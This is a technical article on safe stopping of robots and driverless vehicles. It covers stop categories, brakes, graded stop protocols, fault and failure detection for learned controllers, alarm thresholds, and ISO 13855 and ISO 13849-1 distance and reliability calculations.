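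The versions of safe stop 1 differ greatly in what happens when the drive is faulty. In the timed version, the drive starts braking and the power goes off after a fixed delay, whether or not the motor has slowed. Nothing monitors the braking during that delay, and Werner and colleagues warn that the motor could keep running unnoticed or even accelerate.

Suppose the warehouse vehicle uses the timed version with a delay of one second, and its spring brakes close when the power goes off. If a faulty drive accelerates at 1.5 m/s² instead of braking, the vehicle is moving at 3 m/s when the delay ends and has covered 2.25 m. The spring brakes need another 3 m, so the vehicle stops after 5.25 m instead of 0.75 m. In the monitored version, the drive's safety circuit checks the deceleration and cuts the power as soon as the vehicle fails to slow down as it should. If that takes 0.1 s, the vehicle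 stops in about 1.1 m. Werner and colleagues consider the monitored version essential for sugar centrifuges, whose drums weigh tons and can break loose if they speed up while unbalanced.

Safe stop 2 ends in a safe operating stop, in which the motor holds its position under power while the drive monitors it for drift. This suits a machine tool whose operator has to measure a workpiece halfway through the job, because cutting the power would lose the position. If the drive detects movement, it triggers STO. A category 2 stop can therefore turn into a category 0 stop at any time, so the machine has to be safe after either.

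Safely limited speed lets the motor run, but the drive stops it if it exceeds a set limit. At 0.5 m/s, the warehouse vehicle would need about 13 cm to stop, including its 0.1 s reaction time, compared with 90 cm at full speed. Werner and colleagues stress that no single speed is safe for every machine, so the limit has to come from the risk assessment or from a standard for that type of machine.

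### An empty arm, a load overhead and a patient

For an empty robot arm in a factory, category 1 is usually the best choice. Pilz describes an arrangement in which a higher-level safety controller can brake all the joints together, which helps keep the gripper on its planned path. The power then goes off and brakes hold the arm's weight. If the drive is faulty, category 0 is an acceptable fallback, because the arm has no load to drop and good brakes will hold it. Category 2 would save some time at restart, but it would leave the arm under power near anyone who came to inspect it.

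Suppose the arm is holding a heavy part overhead while a worker reaches underneath. A category 0 stop removes the motor torque at once, but the brakes take time to close. In free fall, a load drops 5 cm in 0.1 s and reaches 1 m/s. Gears and friction make the real drop smaller, but the motors should still hold the load until the brakes have closed, and only then lose power. This is a category 1 stop with brake control. The gripper needs the same attention, since a vacuum gripper may release the part when its pump loses power, even if every joint is locked.

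The brake is now what keeps the part off the worker. An information sheet that Werner and colleagues reprint sets out how much brake is enough for vertical axes during normal running:

- A single holding brake is enough only if the load is in a safe position whenever someone reaches in.
- If hands and arms can get under the load, the machine must also test the brake regularly, at least every eight hours or once per shift.
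- If people cannot avoid standing underneath, a tested brake is no longer enough, and a second brake is one of the accepted solutions.

In the static test the motor pushes against the closed brake with 1.3 times the load torque. If the arm and part together load the shoulder joint with 500 newton metres, the brake has to hold 650.

Category 0 and Category 1 stops both seem poorly suited to a robot lifting a patient from a bed. Category 0 could drop the patient. Category 1 with good brakes prevents the fall but leaves the patient hanging in a locked machine until the power returns or someone finds another way to lower them. Category 2 is the better first response, because powered arms can hold the patient and then lower them. But a fault in the holding function leads to STO, so the robot also needs brakes that can hold a person's weight and a way for staff to lower the patient by hand.

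Werner and colleagues state that an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so the drive power always ends up off and a vertical axis needs mechanical brakes. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) report in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning and safety, that the 2016 edition of IEC 60204-1 makes an exception where keeping the power on prevents additional hazards and the machine monitors its standstill. There is a good case for applying that exception to a patient lift. Removing power is also a problem for balancing robots. Ding and colleagues rule out category 0 for their humanoid's stop and only tentatively compare the stop to category 1.

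### Graded responses

A robot can also pass through milder states before it stops. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, a November proposal from the company Wybe Labs, argue that withdrawing a robot's permission to act is different from physically stopping it. Doing either halfway through a transfer from bed to wheelchair may cause the very injury that the oversight was meant to prevent. They propose six steps:

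1. The robot switches to a restricted fallback mode.
2. It reduces its speed and autonomy to the minimum it needs to reach a safe point in the task.
3. It continues to a safe intermediate state, such as the patient back in a supported position or the load on the nearest safe surface.
4. It asks a qualified person to take over and reports its state and what triggered the request.
5. If nobody takes over within a set time, it makes a category 1 or 2 stop.
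6. A collision, excessive force or a sudden exit from its permitted area may require a category 0 stop, whatever the robot is doing.

In *Physical AI Safety*, an article in the trade magazine Automation World, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) applies similar reasoning to factories. Stopping a physical action midway can create new risks, so engineers should approve the exit states in advance. Loss of permission is also different from a fault. If a warehouse closes an aisle while the example vehicle is halfway down it, nothing on the vehicle has failed and driving out may be safe, but the vehicle is no longer authorised to be there. Someone must decide beforehand whether it drives out or parks.

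Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved plan. Random timing alone can easily miss short phases. If the dangerous part of a one-minute cycle lasts two seconds, thirty random trials have a 36 per cent chance of missing it. Testers should therefore also interrupt every phase on purpose.

Grading the stop response helps a great deal when an immediate stop would hurt someone, as in the patient transfer, but it adds logic that can fail. With MammoBot's eight phases, a single stop response gives eight cases to check, while six responses could give 48. The monitoring that starts the sequence can also fail. Eide and Holt acknowledge that false signals could force a dangerous stop or hide a real problem, and they call for redundant monitors, which add more equipment.

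Their third step also assumes that the robot can still finish the movement. If the force sensor that keeps the grip gentle has failed, carrying on to the wheelchair may be worse than holding still. Gao and colleagues describe a fallback ladder that gives priority to responses that remain feasible without the failed components, which is a better basis for choosing. The designer can combine the two ideas by listing, for each intermediate state, the sensors, joints and power supplies that the robot needs to get there.

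The sixth step fits the patient transfer badly. A patient who grabs the bed rail could push the force over its limit, and cutting the power in response could drop them, so the robot should stop pushing but keep supporting the patient. Eide and Holt write that a risk assessment should determine the stop category, and for this robot it would hardly ever lead to category 0 during the lift.

Eide and Holt have not tested the protocol or set time limits for its steps. They also leave open whether withdrawing permission is a safety function that needs a reliability rating. For the patient transfer, it should be treated as one. Werner and colleagues cite the machinery standard ISO 12100, which defines a safety function as one whose failure can directly increase the risk, and withdrawing permission at the wrong moment does this.

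A sensible compromise is to back up the graded stop with a simple one. The warehouse vehicle might slow to 0.5 m/s and roll to a parking bay, while an independent safety controller stops it if it is still moving after ten seconds, or immediately if the scanner detects anyone or fails. An error in the parking software may then delay the vehicle but does not remove the protection. Most warehouse vehicles do not need this arrangement because they can stop where they are.

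### Latching, reset and restart

Under the Machinery Regulation, an emergency stop stays engaged until someone releases it, and releasing it permits a restart but does not trigger one. Werner and colleagues add that people must reset the device where they triggered the stop, so they can check from there that the danger zone is clear. In a large cell with several doors, the person at the reset device may not see every corner, which is a good reason to put the start control where the view is better.

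The rules for protective stops are less strict. Gao and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that share space with workers, allows a robot to resume automatically under defined conditions after a monitored stop.

The designer therefore has to distinguish between two events that may look identical from outside. When someone walks past the warehouse vehicle and leaves the scanner's zone, a working scanner has detected that the way is clear, so the stop need not latch and the vehicle may drive on by itself. When the scanner fails its self-test and then passes the next one, the stop must latch, because the "clear" signal comes from a device that has just proved unreliable.

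### From the safe state back to the task

Gao and colleagues distinguish three stages. Safe-state recovery removes the immediate hazard, task recovery restores the conditions under which the robot could still reach its goal, and task resumption is the continued execution of the task. A warehouse vehicle that has stopped with its brakes applied has completed only the first stage. If its load slid forward during the stop, someone has to straighten the load (task recovery) before the vehicle drives on to deliver it (task resumption).

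Restarting the software does not do any of this by itself. A saved plan describes the world as it was before the stop, so the robot needs fresh observations before it reuses the plan. On MammoBot, a patient may have shifted during the stop, and the arm could push against the patient's body if it continued its old movement. It is safer to detect the posture again, calculate a new path and have the radiographer approve it. Stefanakos and colleagues already require posture detection and operator approval before a first movement, so the same checks can be repeated after a stop.

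Some failures call for a slower return to operation. Eide and Holt propose four stages for a robot that has lost its permission to operate: a period in which a person confirms each consequential action, a supervised trial, an audit of the cause and, if the permission was revoked, full recertification. These stages are reasonable after a robot's control model has misjudged its surroundings, because a reset leaves the model unchanged, but they would be excessive after someone stepped through a light curtain. Eide and Holt also argue that operators who expect every suspension to be permanent will try to avoid detection instead of fixing the problem.

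### Dropped loads, trapped people and blocked exits

Loads can fall when designers assume that a holding brake will always work as well as it did when new. Brake linings harden with age, which can increase the distance a load travels before it stops, even if the brake still passes a static test. Werner and colleagues therefore also recommend braking a moving load at least once a year and measuring how far it travels. They add that a fault in the drive's power unit immediately weakens or ends the drive's braking, even in drives with built-in safety functions, because the power unit has only one channel. A controlled stop therefore needs a mechanical backup wherever people depend on it.

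A stop can also hold someone in place. The die-casting robot that killed an operator in 1984 pinned him against a steel pole, and freezing a robot in such a position keeps the pressure on the person. Releasing the brakes may free them, or it may let the arm sink further onto them. Designers have to provide a way to free the person for each posture in which the robot could trap someone, such as a small powered retreat or a brake release for one joint at a time, and the people on site have to know how to use it.

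After an emergency stop the motor cannot turn, but its terminals may still carry dangerous voltage. Workers sometimes mistake the stop for electrical isolation, but anyone repairing the electrical equipment has to switch off the mains and lock the switch first.

Standing still is the wrong safe state in some places, even for the warehouse vehicle. If its scanner fails in the doorway of a fire exit, the latched stop leaves a 300 kg vehicle with locked wheels blocking the escape route. The simplest remedy is to plan routes that avoid such doorways. Where the vehicle has to use one, its controller can keep it from entering until the far side is free, and a hand-operated brake release lets people push the vehicle out of the way on a level floor.

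## Detecting that something has failed

A well-chosen safe state is useless if nothing triggers the stop, and failures inside a robot often leave no visible sign. A crashed program is easy to detect because it stops sending messages. But a short circuit can keep a "clear" signal on indefinitely, and a machine-learning controller can move an arm to the wrong place while every component works. These failures need different checks, which become less dependable as the failures become subtler.

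### Dead programs and lost links

A watchdog can supervise a program as well as a radio link. On the warehouse vehicle, the driving program restarts the watchdog's timer whenever it completes a cycle. If the program crashes or gets stuck in a loop, the timer runs out and cuts the current that holds the brakes open. The timer needs its own clock and its own path to the brakes, or the fault that halts the program may halt the timer too.

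A heartbeat does the same for a link between two devices. One device sends a short message at fixed intervals, and each message resets a watchdog on the other. Suppose the vehicle's scanner sends a heartbeat every 20 ms and the safety controller allows 100 ms of silence. Interference can then block four messages in a row without stopping the vehicle, but after a cable breaks, the vehicle rolls up to 15 cm before the controller reacts. With the 192 ms that the Siemens humanoid's radio link tolerates, this vehicle would roll up to 29 cm.

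A heartbeat only shows that the part of the program sending it is still running. If another part evaluates the scanner data, that part can freeze unnoticed. The program should therefore send the heartbeat only after finishing every safety-related step in the right order. The sensor itself also needs to add a counter or time stamp to its data, since a frozen camera may keep sending its last image on schedule.

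Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, simulated a frozen camera on a surgical robot by repeating old images in ten runs. A detector that looked for unusual single images caught one of the ten runs with the wrist camera and none with a fixed camera, because each repeated image was normal on its own. Their own detector, which follows changes over time, caught nine with the wrist camera and all ten with the fixed camera, but it took 1.7 s on average with the wrist camera. They concede that a dedicated check may be enough for this fault. Sensor noise makes successive images from a working camera differ in at least a few pixels, so a simple comparison could detect the freeze much faster.

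### Broken sensors and wiring

A watchdog does not detect a sensor that sends wrong readings on time, so the usual remedy is a second channel. A safety scanner typically sends its "clear" signal over two wires, and the safety controller lets the vehicle drive only while both are live. If one drops and the other stays live for longer than a short tolerance, the controller stops the vehicle because it cannot determine which wire is right. With a third channel, the controller could take a majority vote and keep the vehicle moving, which is useful in fail-operational machines.

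Comparing the wires reveals a fault only when the signals should change. If damaged insulation connects one wire to the 24-volt supply, both wires stay live as normal while the path is clear, so the fault can remain hidden for weeks. A second short circuit could then leave the vehicle unable to stop for a person.

Test pulses reveal the first short circuit early. The scanner switches each wire off, too briefly to affect the brakes, and checks that the voltage falls. If it doesn't, the wire is drawing power from somewhere else. Pulsing the two wires at different moments also reveals a short circuit between them, because the live wire then keeps the other's voltage from falling. The reliability calculation for the stop includes the share of dangerous failures that such tests detect, known as diagnostic coverage.

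Duplication fails when both channels are wrong in the same way. Dust can blind two identical scanners mounted side by side, and two copies of a program contain the same errors. Pairing a laser scanner with radar reduces this risk, but the two will disagree more often, because they detect different things even when both are working.

Plausibility checks compare a reading with what is physically possible or with a different kind of measurement. If the vehicle's wheel sensor reports 1.5 m/s and then 3 m/s ten milliseconds later, the vehicle would have had to accelerate at 150 m/s², a hundred times its braking rate, so the reading must be wrong. The controller needs a second source to detect a steady false reading. If the wheel sensor reports 1.5 m/s while successive laser scans show no movement relative to the aisle, either the wheels are slipping or a sensor has failed. These checks need little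 computation and catch gross errors, but a check for impossible jumps misses a sensor that drifts by one per cent a week.

### Residuals and the momentum observer

A mathematical model of the machine allows a finer comparison. The residual is the gap between the model's prediction and the measurement. With a perfect model and no fault, it would be zero.

In the lecture slides *Detection and isolation of robot actuation faults (and collisions)*, De Luca simulates a two-joint arm whose motors each lose all torque for several seconds. The joint positions give no clear sign of the faults, but the residuals reproduce the torque missing at each joint. On a real two-joint device, the method also detected a 10 per cent loss of motor power. Because the motor drive caused noise, De Luca counted a fault only after the residual stayed above its threshold for 0.02 s.

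A push from outside affects an arm's motion much as a faulty motor does, so the same calculation can detect collisions without touch sensors. Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017), in *Robot Collisions*, compare several ways of doing this and take the momentum observer as their reference method. Commercial arms such as KUKA's iiwa have used it. Its formula is:

r(t) = K · [ p(t) − p(0) − ∫₀ᵗ (τ − β + r) ds ]

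- **r** is the residual, with one value per joint. It estimates the torque that something outside the robot exerts on that joint.
- **p** is the arm's momentum, the joint speeds multiplied by the inertia matrix, which describes how hard the arm is to set in motion in its present posture. **p(0)** is the momentum at the start.
- **τ** is the motor torque, calculated from the motor currents.
- **β** is the model's correction for gravity and for the forces that the moving joints exert on one another.
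- **The integral** adds up these torques from the start until now (s is the time in between), which gives the change in momentum that the observer expects.
- **r inside the integral** is the outside torque estimated so far. Including it stops the residual from growing once it accounts for the gap.
- **K** is the gain, which sets how fast the residual reacts.

If the model is exact, the residual approaches the true outside torque, closing 63 per cent of the remaining gap every 1/K seconds, or every 20 ms when K is 50 per second. If the arm hits someone and the impact puts 10 newton metres on a joint whose alarm threshold is 5, the residual crosses the threshold after about 14 ms. A contact that puts 4 newton metres on the joint never crosses it, however long the contact lasts.

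The formula does not need the joints' acceleration, which is very noisy when computed from position readings. It also helps locate the contact. A collision with the third link, for example, loads only the first three joints, so the last joint with a clear residual usually indicates which link made contact.

On a real arm, the residual is never quite zero, because current measurements are noisy, the model is inexact, and friction changes with load and temperature. Haddadin and colleagues therefore run the arm without contact for a sufficiently long time and set each joint's threshold slightly above the largest residual recorded. This limits false alarms but misses light contacts and can delay the detection of soft ones. A lower gain filters out some of the noise but adds further delay. *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025) describes an attempt to avoid this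 trade-off by adding inertial sensors.

Detection depends a great deal on the quality of the arm. *Learning-Enhanced Observer for Sensorless Task-Null-Space Compliant Control* (2026) found that a momentum observer worked well in simulation, but that its output on the real arm depended heavily on posture. *CoPRE* (2026) reports that on low-cost arms its own method caught 82.2 per cent of contacts, compared with 42.2 per cent for a detector based on a model of the arm's dynamics. Even the better method missed more than one contact in six, so such an arm should also be light or slow enough that a missed contact does not injure anyone.

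### When every component works and the controller is wrong

Suppose an arm with a learned controller reaches for a cup, fails to grasp it, and moves its empty gripper to the shelf. The heartbeats still arrive on time, the duplicate channels agree, and the residuals stay small because the arm is moving as commanded, so none of these checks detects the failure.

Many of these controllers are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *OGAM* (2026) tested four of them on ten instructions, and all four succeeded every time. When only the wording of the instructions changed, OpenVLA's success rate fell to 48 per cent and the best model's to 92 per cent.

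A failure detector for such a controller calculates a score during the run and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The score can be based on the controller's uncertainty. For example, the detector can have the controller propose several movements for the same image and measure how much they differ. This takes time. In tests reported in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), one method that compares 256 proposals needed 1.45 s per step. The detector can also miss a failure if the controller is consistently wrong, as when every proposal closes the gripper in the same empty spot.

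Other detectors measure how much the current situation differs from the training data or from stored runs. They can catch a consistent error if it leads to an unfamiliar situation, but they also react to harmless changes, such as a new object on the table. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) therefore adds a second model that discards deviations that do not threaten the task.

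A detector can also use the controller's internal features, which are the numbers its neural network computes when turning images into movements. *SAFE* (2025) trained a small network to recognise failing runs from these features, using labelled successes and failures from several tasks. The small network adds less than a millisecond per step. *SAFE* compared this method with the other approaches in simulation, on four combinations of controller and benchmark. The table shows the score of the best method of each kind on new tasks. The score is the probability that the method rates a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

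| Source of the score | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the controller's own outputs (two combinations only) | 56% | 62% |
| Differences between ten proposed movements | 71% | 71% |
| Distance from stored runs, measured in the internal features | 81% | 74% |
| Small network trained on the internal features | 81% | 78% |

The trained network was no better than the distance method on familiar tasks and only four points better on new ones. On new tasks, it still gave a successful run a higher failure score than a failed one in over a fifth of comparisons. In tests of 13 tasks on a real robot arm, one version of the network scored best and another roughly matched the best distance method.

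Such scores can also overstate how well a detector works. In the simulations in *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), every failed run continued until a time limit, so a score that only counted elapsed steps separated failures from successes perfectly. Detectors modelled on *SAFE* also passed a stricter test that used only the early part of each run, so they measure more than elapsed time.

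*OGAM* monitors which object in the image receives the controller's attention, a set of internal weights. The monitor caught 87 to 100 per cent of failures, depending on the controller, and needlessly stopped 3 to 5 per cent of successful runs. In most of the failures it did not catch, the attention was on the right object but the gripper missed it.

Huang and colleagues' detector is better suited to physical errors because it applies the idea of a residual to camera images. A network learns from successful demonstrations how the scene should change after a given movement, and the score measures how poorly the new image matches that expectation. They tested it on four surgical tasks, two simulated and two on a real robot, with synthetic tissue. With the wrist camera, it caught 95.6 per cent of 320 failed runs and raised a false alarm in two of 80 successful ones.

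The researchers had induced 230 of those failures, for example by forcing the gripper open. The detector caught 98.7 per cent of the induced failures but only 87.8 per cent of those that the controller produced by itself, and the lower figure is a better guide to how it would perform in practice. Camera placement mattered even more, as the detector caught only 46.2 per cent of all failures with the fixed camera. With the wrist camera, the alarm came an average of 0.98 s after the failure began. The warehouse vehicle travels almost 1.5 m in that time, so a detector this slow could supplement a scanner but not replace it.

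### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold using only successful runs. For each task, Huang and colleagues recorded 19 successful runs and set the threshold at the highest score reached in any of them. If a twentieth successful run follows under the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score. The new run therefore has at most a one in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold and causing a false alarm.

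In general, the designer chooses a tolerated false-alarm rate α and sorts the peaks of N successful runs from lowest to highest. The threshold is the peak at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 runs and an α of 5 per cent, this is the 95th peak. The position cannot exceed N, so α cannot be lower than 1/(N + 1). A false-alarm rate of one in a thousand therefore requires at least 999 successful runs.

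The threshold can also vary during the run. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) argues for this because scores change naturally as a task progresses. But when Huang and colleagues tried this with the wrist camera, the detection rate fell from 95.6 to 87.5 per cent, although the two false alarms disappeared.

The guarantee limits false alarms per run, regardless of how many checks the run contains, but it does not limit missed failures. It also depends on new runs resembling the recorded ones, and new lighting or a worn gripper can make them differ. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) therefore calls its threshold a calibration rule, not a safety guarantee.

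Xu and colleagues tested such changes on a two-armed robot that folded a towel or wiped up a spill, using detectors trained only on successful runs. They set the detectors' thresholds under normal conditions, then crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, or used a green towel for the spill. Most detectors did worse with the old thresholds, and some flagged nearly every successful run. The researchers note that many of these successes were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been justified. Thresholds set under the new conditions worked better.

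In simulation, the old thresholds still worked well after the researchers moved the camera by 10 cm during a run. The best detectors scored about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on the real robot. The score averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing would give 50 per cent. These detectors are useful for spotting failed tasks, but they are not reliable enough to prevent injuries on their own.

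### How many needless stops a shift can bear

Raising a detector's alarm threshold causes fewer false alarms but more missed failures. Speed alone is a poor measure of a detector, because one that raises the alarm at the start of every run is useless, even though it is as fast as possible. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) therefore excludes such detectors from its speed ranking.

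Even a low false-alarm rate can cause many needless stops when a robot checks itself constantly. Suppose the warehouse vehicle uses a camera and a neural network to recognise people, and a runtime monitor checks the network ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour. If one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, the vehicle makes 3.6 needless stops an hour, or about 29 in an eight-hour shift. The next table assumes that every false alarm causes a separate stop and that a person needs two minutes to inspect and reset the vehicle.

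| False alarms per check | Needless stops in eight hours of driving | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 288 | 9.6 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29 | 58 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 | 6 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3 | Under 1 minute |

In practice, false alarms tend to come in clusters, so there are fewer separate stops than false alarms. A reflection on a wet floor, for example, can affect twenty checks in a row. Requiring three alarms in a row before stopping would prevent stops caused by brief glitches but not by such a reflection, and the two extra checks would add 0.2 s and 30 cm to every genuine stop.

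Multiplying a conformal false-alarm rate by the number of runs gives the average number of needless stops. For a vehicle that makes 120 deliveries per shift, each counted as a run, a 5 per cent rate allows an average of six needless stops per shift. To reduce that average to one, the maker needs at least 119 successful runs to set the threshold. The actual rate can be much higher than planned. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues aimed for 5 per cent but measured 7.25 per cent with a simple monitor that checked whether the arm was still moving, and 26.5 per cent with a detector modelled on *SAFE*.

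They also calculated how many false alarms are tolerable. They saved simulated runs at many points and restarted them 128,340 times to compare what happened with and without an intervention. In one of their two main test sets, about 14 per cent of runs failed. Even with a detector that stopped every failing run immediately, one needless reset would have cancelled the savings from five or six correct alarms. Across both sets, such a detector would save nothing overall if it raised false alarms in more than 2.0 to 3.3 per cent of successful runs. None of the real detectors clearly saved anything on these two sets.

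Those failures were all harmless time-outs, so the result concerns productivity. Where a missed failure could injure someone, a higher rate of needless stops is justified, but only if the people on site tolerate them. With 29 false alarms per shift and one real failure every ten shifts, about one alarm in 290 is genuine. An operator who has reset the vehicle hundreds of times for false alarms will reasonably expect the next one to be false too. Resetting without looking saves two minutes, and nobody sees the accidents that the detector prevents. If managers also count deliveries, raising the threshold or switching the detector off may look like an improvement. People come to trust the machine's warnings too little, which is the opposite of automation bias.

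At these rates, it is better to make false alarms less disruptive than to tell operators to take every alarm seriously, which is unlikely to work for long. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues cut the overhead from false alarms by a factor of 3 to 13 by having alarms trigger a short recovery movement instead of a full reset. On the vehicle, a doubtful score from the monitor could reduce the speed to 0.5 m/s, while a failed scanner self-test or a missing heartbeat would still cause a latched stop.

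## Calculating whether the stop is fast enough and reliable enough

An alarm protects people only if the robot stops before it reaches them and the parts that carry out the stop still work. Engineers check the first condition by calculating a distance in metres and the second by calculating a rate of dangerous failures per hour. A good result in one calculation cannot make up for a bad result in the other.

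### The distance a stop needs

ISO 13855 is the standard for positioning scanners, light curtains and similar safeguards. For many years its basic formula was:

S = K · T + C

- S is the separation distance, the shortest permitted distance between the place where the safeguard detects a person and the hazard.
- K is the speed at which people are assumed to approach: 1.6 m/s for walking and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm.
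- T is the overall response time, from detection until the danger has ended.
- C is an allowance for how far a hand or arm can get past the safeguard before it reacts. For a light curtain, Ding and colleagues give it as 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, where d is the thickness in millimetres of the smallest object that the curtain reliably detects.

Suppose a light curtain guards a fixed robot arm that takes 0.3 s to stop, and the curtain detects objects 30 mm thick. At 2.0 m/s a hand covers 600 mm in 0.3 s, and adding the 128 mm allowance for this curtain gives a distance of 728 mm. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* explains that when the result exceeds 500 mm, the designer may repeat the calculation with 1.6 m/s, as long as the final distance is at least 500 mm. The curtain must then stand at least 608 mm from the nearest point the arm can reach.

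The current edition, from November 2024, has a longer formula, S = K · T + DDS + Z. According to the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation, DDS is the old C under a new name, and the designer now calculates it for reaching over, through and under the detection field and uses the largest value. Z adds distance for factors specific to the application, such as measurement error, reflections and brakes that lose torque.

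The 2024 edition also added a calculation for mobile machines. The warehouse vehicle needs this calculation because the hazard moves toward the person. So far, the vehicle's reaction time of 0.1 s has covered only the sensor and the controller, but a full calculation also includes the time the spring brakes take to close. If they take 0.12 s, the vehicle continues at full speed for 0.22 s and then brakes at 1.5 m/s² for one second, so T is 1.22 s.

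At a constant 1.5 m/s the vehicle would cover 1.83 m in 1.22 s, but braking shortens this by 0.75 m, to 1.08 m. A person walking toward it at 1.6 m/s covers 1.95 m in the same time. The scanner therefore has to detect the person about 3.0 m away, before any allowance for reach or uncertainty. The formula also has a term for a machine that is still speeding up when it detects someone, but that term is zero here because 1.5 m/s is the vehicle's top speed. A vehicle that could keep accelerating at 1.5 m/s² until its brakes closed would reach 1.83 m/s and need 1.48 m to stop.

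If the maker replaces the scanner with a camera and a neural network that adds 0.3 s of computing time, the vehicle starts to brake 0.3 s later. The vehicle and the person approach each other at 3.1 m/s during that delay, so the gap between them shrinks by another 0.93 m before braking starts. The table compares that delay with other changes.

| Vehicle | Total time | Vehicle travels | Person travels | Together |
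|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 1.22 s | 1.08 m | 1.95 m | 3.03 m |
| With 0.3 s of extra computing | 1.52 s | 1.53 m | 2.43 m | 3.96 m |
| With brakes 20 per cent weaker | 1.47 s | 1.27 m | 2.35 m | 3.62 m |
| With brakes twice as strong | 0.72 s | 0.71 m | 1.15 m | 1.86 m |
| Limited to 1.0 m/s | 0.89 s | 0.55 m | 1.42 m | 1.97 m |
| Limited to 1.0 m/s, with extra computing | 1.19 s | 0.85 m | 1.90 m | 2.75 m |

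Stronger brakes shorten the stopping distance most, but they may throw the load off. A lower speed limit more than offsets the distance added by the slow network, and its only drawback is longer delivery times.

The delay may be longer than 0.3 s. The standard itself, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), defines a device's response time as the maximum, so an average computing time is the wrong figure. If the network processes one image at a time and a person steps out just after the camera has taken an image, the next image may come up to 0.3 s later, and the network then needs another 0.3 s to process it. In that case the extra distance is 1.86 m. Pilz adds that engineers measuring T on a finished machine use the highest of ten measurements.

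A 1.08 m zone covers the vehicle's own stopping distance, so it would protect somebody standing still, but somebody walking toward the vehicle would meet it while it was still moving at about 1.3 m/s. Even the full 3.03 m zone is sized for people who walk, because ISO 13855 leaves out running, jumping and falling. A person jogging toward the vehicle at 3 m/s would reach it while it was still moving at nearly 0.8 m/s. The standard also covers only people aged 14 and over, so a delivery robot in a shop or a hospital corridor needs a separate safety argument for children.

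A large zone also does not help where the scanner's view is blocked. If racks hide people walking toward the vehicle until they are 1 m away, the vehicle has to approach the corner at no more than about 0.45 m/s.

If a standard exists for the particular type of machine, its distances take precedence over those from the general formula. For the warehouse vehicle, that standard is ISO 3691-4, on driverless industrial trucks. The general calculation is still a useful check because it shows which assumptions about people the zone depends on.

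### The level of reliability a stop needs

The usual standard for the second calculation is ISO 13849-1, on the safety-related parts of control systems, now in its fourth edition (2023). *A new edition of EN ISO 13849-1:2023* (2023), a notice from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, says the standard applies to electrical, hydraulic, pneumatic and mechanical controls. ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions from performance level (PL) a, the lowest, to PL e. A parallel standard, IEC 62061, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 3.

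Both scales are based on PFHD, the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the robot unable to stop when it should, so a broken wire that stops the vehicle unnecessarily does not count. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) reports that the new edition shortened the abbreviation to PFH and calls the quantity an average frequency, with no technical change.

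| PL | Dangerous failures per hour | Matching SIL | One failure per robot, at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | None | Every 1.1 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | Every 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 | Every 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | Every 114 years |
| e | Below 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | Every 1,140 years |

The last column assumes that the robot runs day and night. Its values are averages over many robots, and any one robot can fail in its first week.

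A stop that protects people from an industrial robot or driverless truck usually has to meet PL d. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 made PL d the default for robot arms, together with a structure that tolerates any single fault, and ISO 3691-4 requires PL d for the system that detects people in a truck's path. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 sets requirements for each function separately, so a designer has to look up the requirement for the particular stop instead of relying on the old default.

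If no standard for the machine sets the level, the designer can use the risk graph in an annex to ISO 13849-1. It combines the severity of the possible injury, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they can avoid it. For a 300 kg vehicle, which can cause permanent injury and meets people many times a day, the graph gives PL d if they can get out of the way and PL e if they hardly can. DGUV lists three circumstances, any one of which justifies the worse rating for avoidance: the danger arises too fast, there is no room to step aside, or people cannot perceive it coming. A quiet electric vehicle approaching from behind in a narrow aisle meets at least one and possibly two. The designer may go down one level if the hazardous event is improbable, but must justify and document that choice.

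The 2023 edition also requires a written specification for each safety function before the design starts. The specification covers the triggering event, the required reaction, the performance level, the permitted response time, the behaviour when the power fails and the conditions for a restart. For the example vehicle, the 1.22 s and the PL d would appear in the same document, which makes it harder to improve one while worsening the other. For example, a programmer who adds a filter against false alarms can see how much of the permitted response time is left.

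### From single parts to a failure rate

A control system's PFHD depends on its structure, how long its parts last, how many of their failures the system detects, and whether one cause can disable two channels at once.

The standard sorts structures into five categories, which Hauke, Bömer and colleagues (2025), in *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen*, a German guide to the standard, describe as follows:

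- Category B has one channel of suitable ordinary parts. One fault can disable the stop, and the best possible rating is PL b.
- Category 1 also has one channel, but with parts that have proved themselves in similar uses. It can reach PL c. Microprocessors and other complex electronics do not count as proven parts, because they can fail in too many unforeseeable ways.
- Category 2 adds separate test equipment that checks the channel regularly. The stop can still fail unnoticed between two tests, and PL d is the maximum.
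- Category 3 keeps working after any single fault, usually because it has two channels. Some faults may stay hidden and add up. It can reach PL e.
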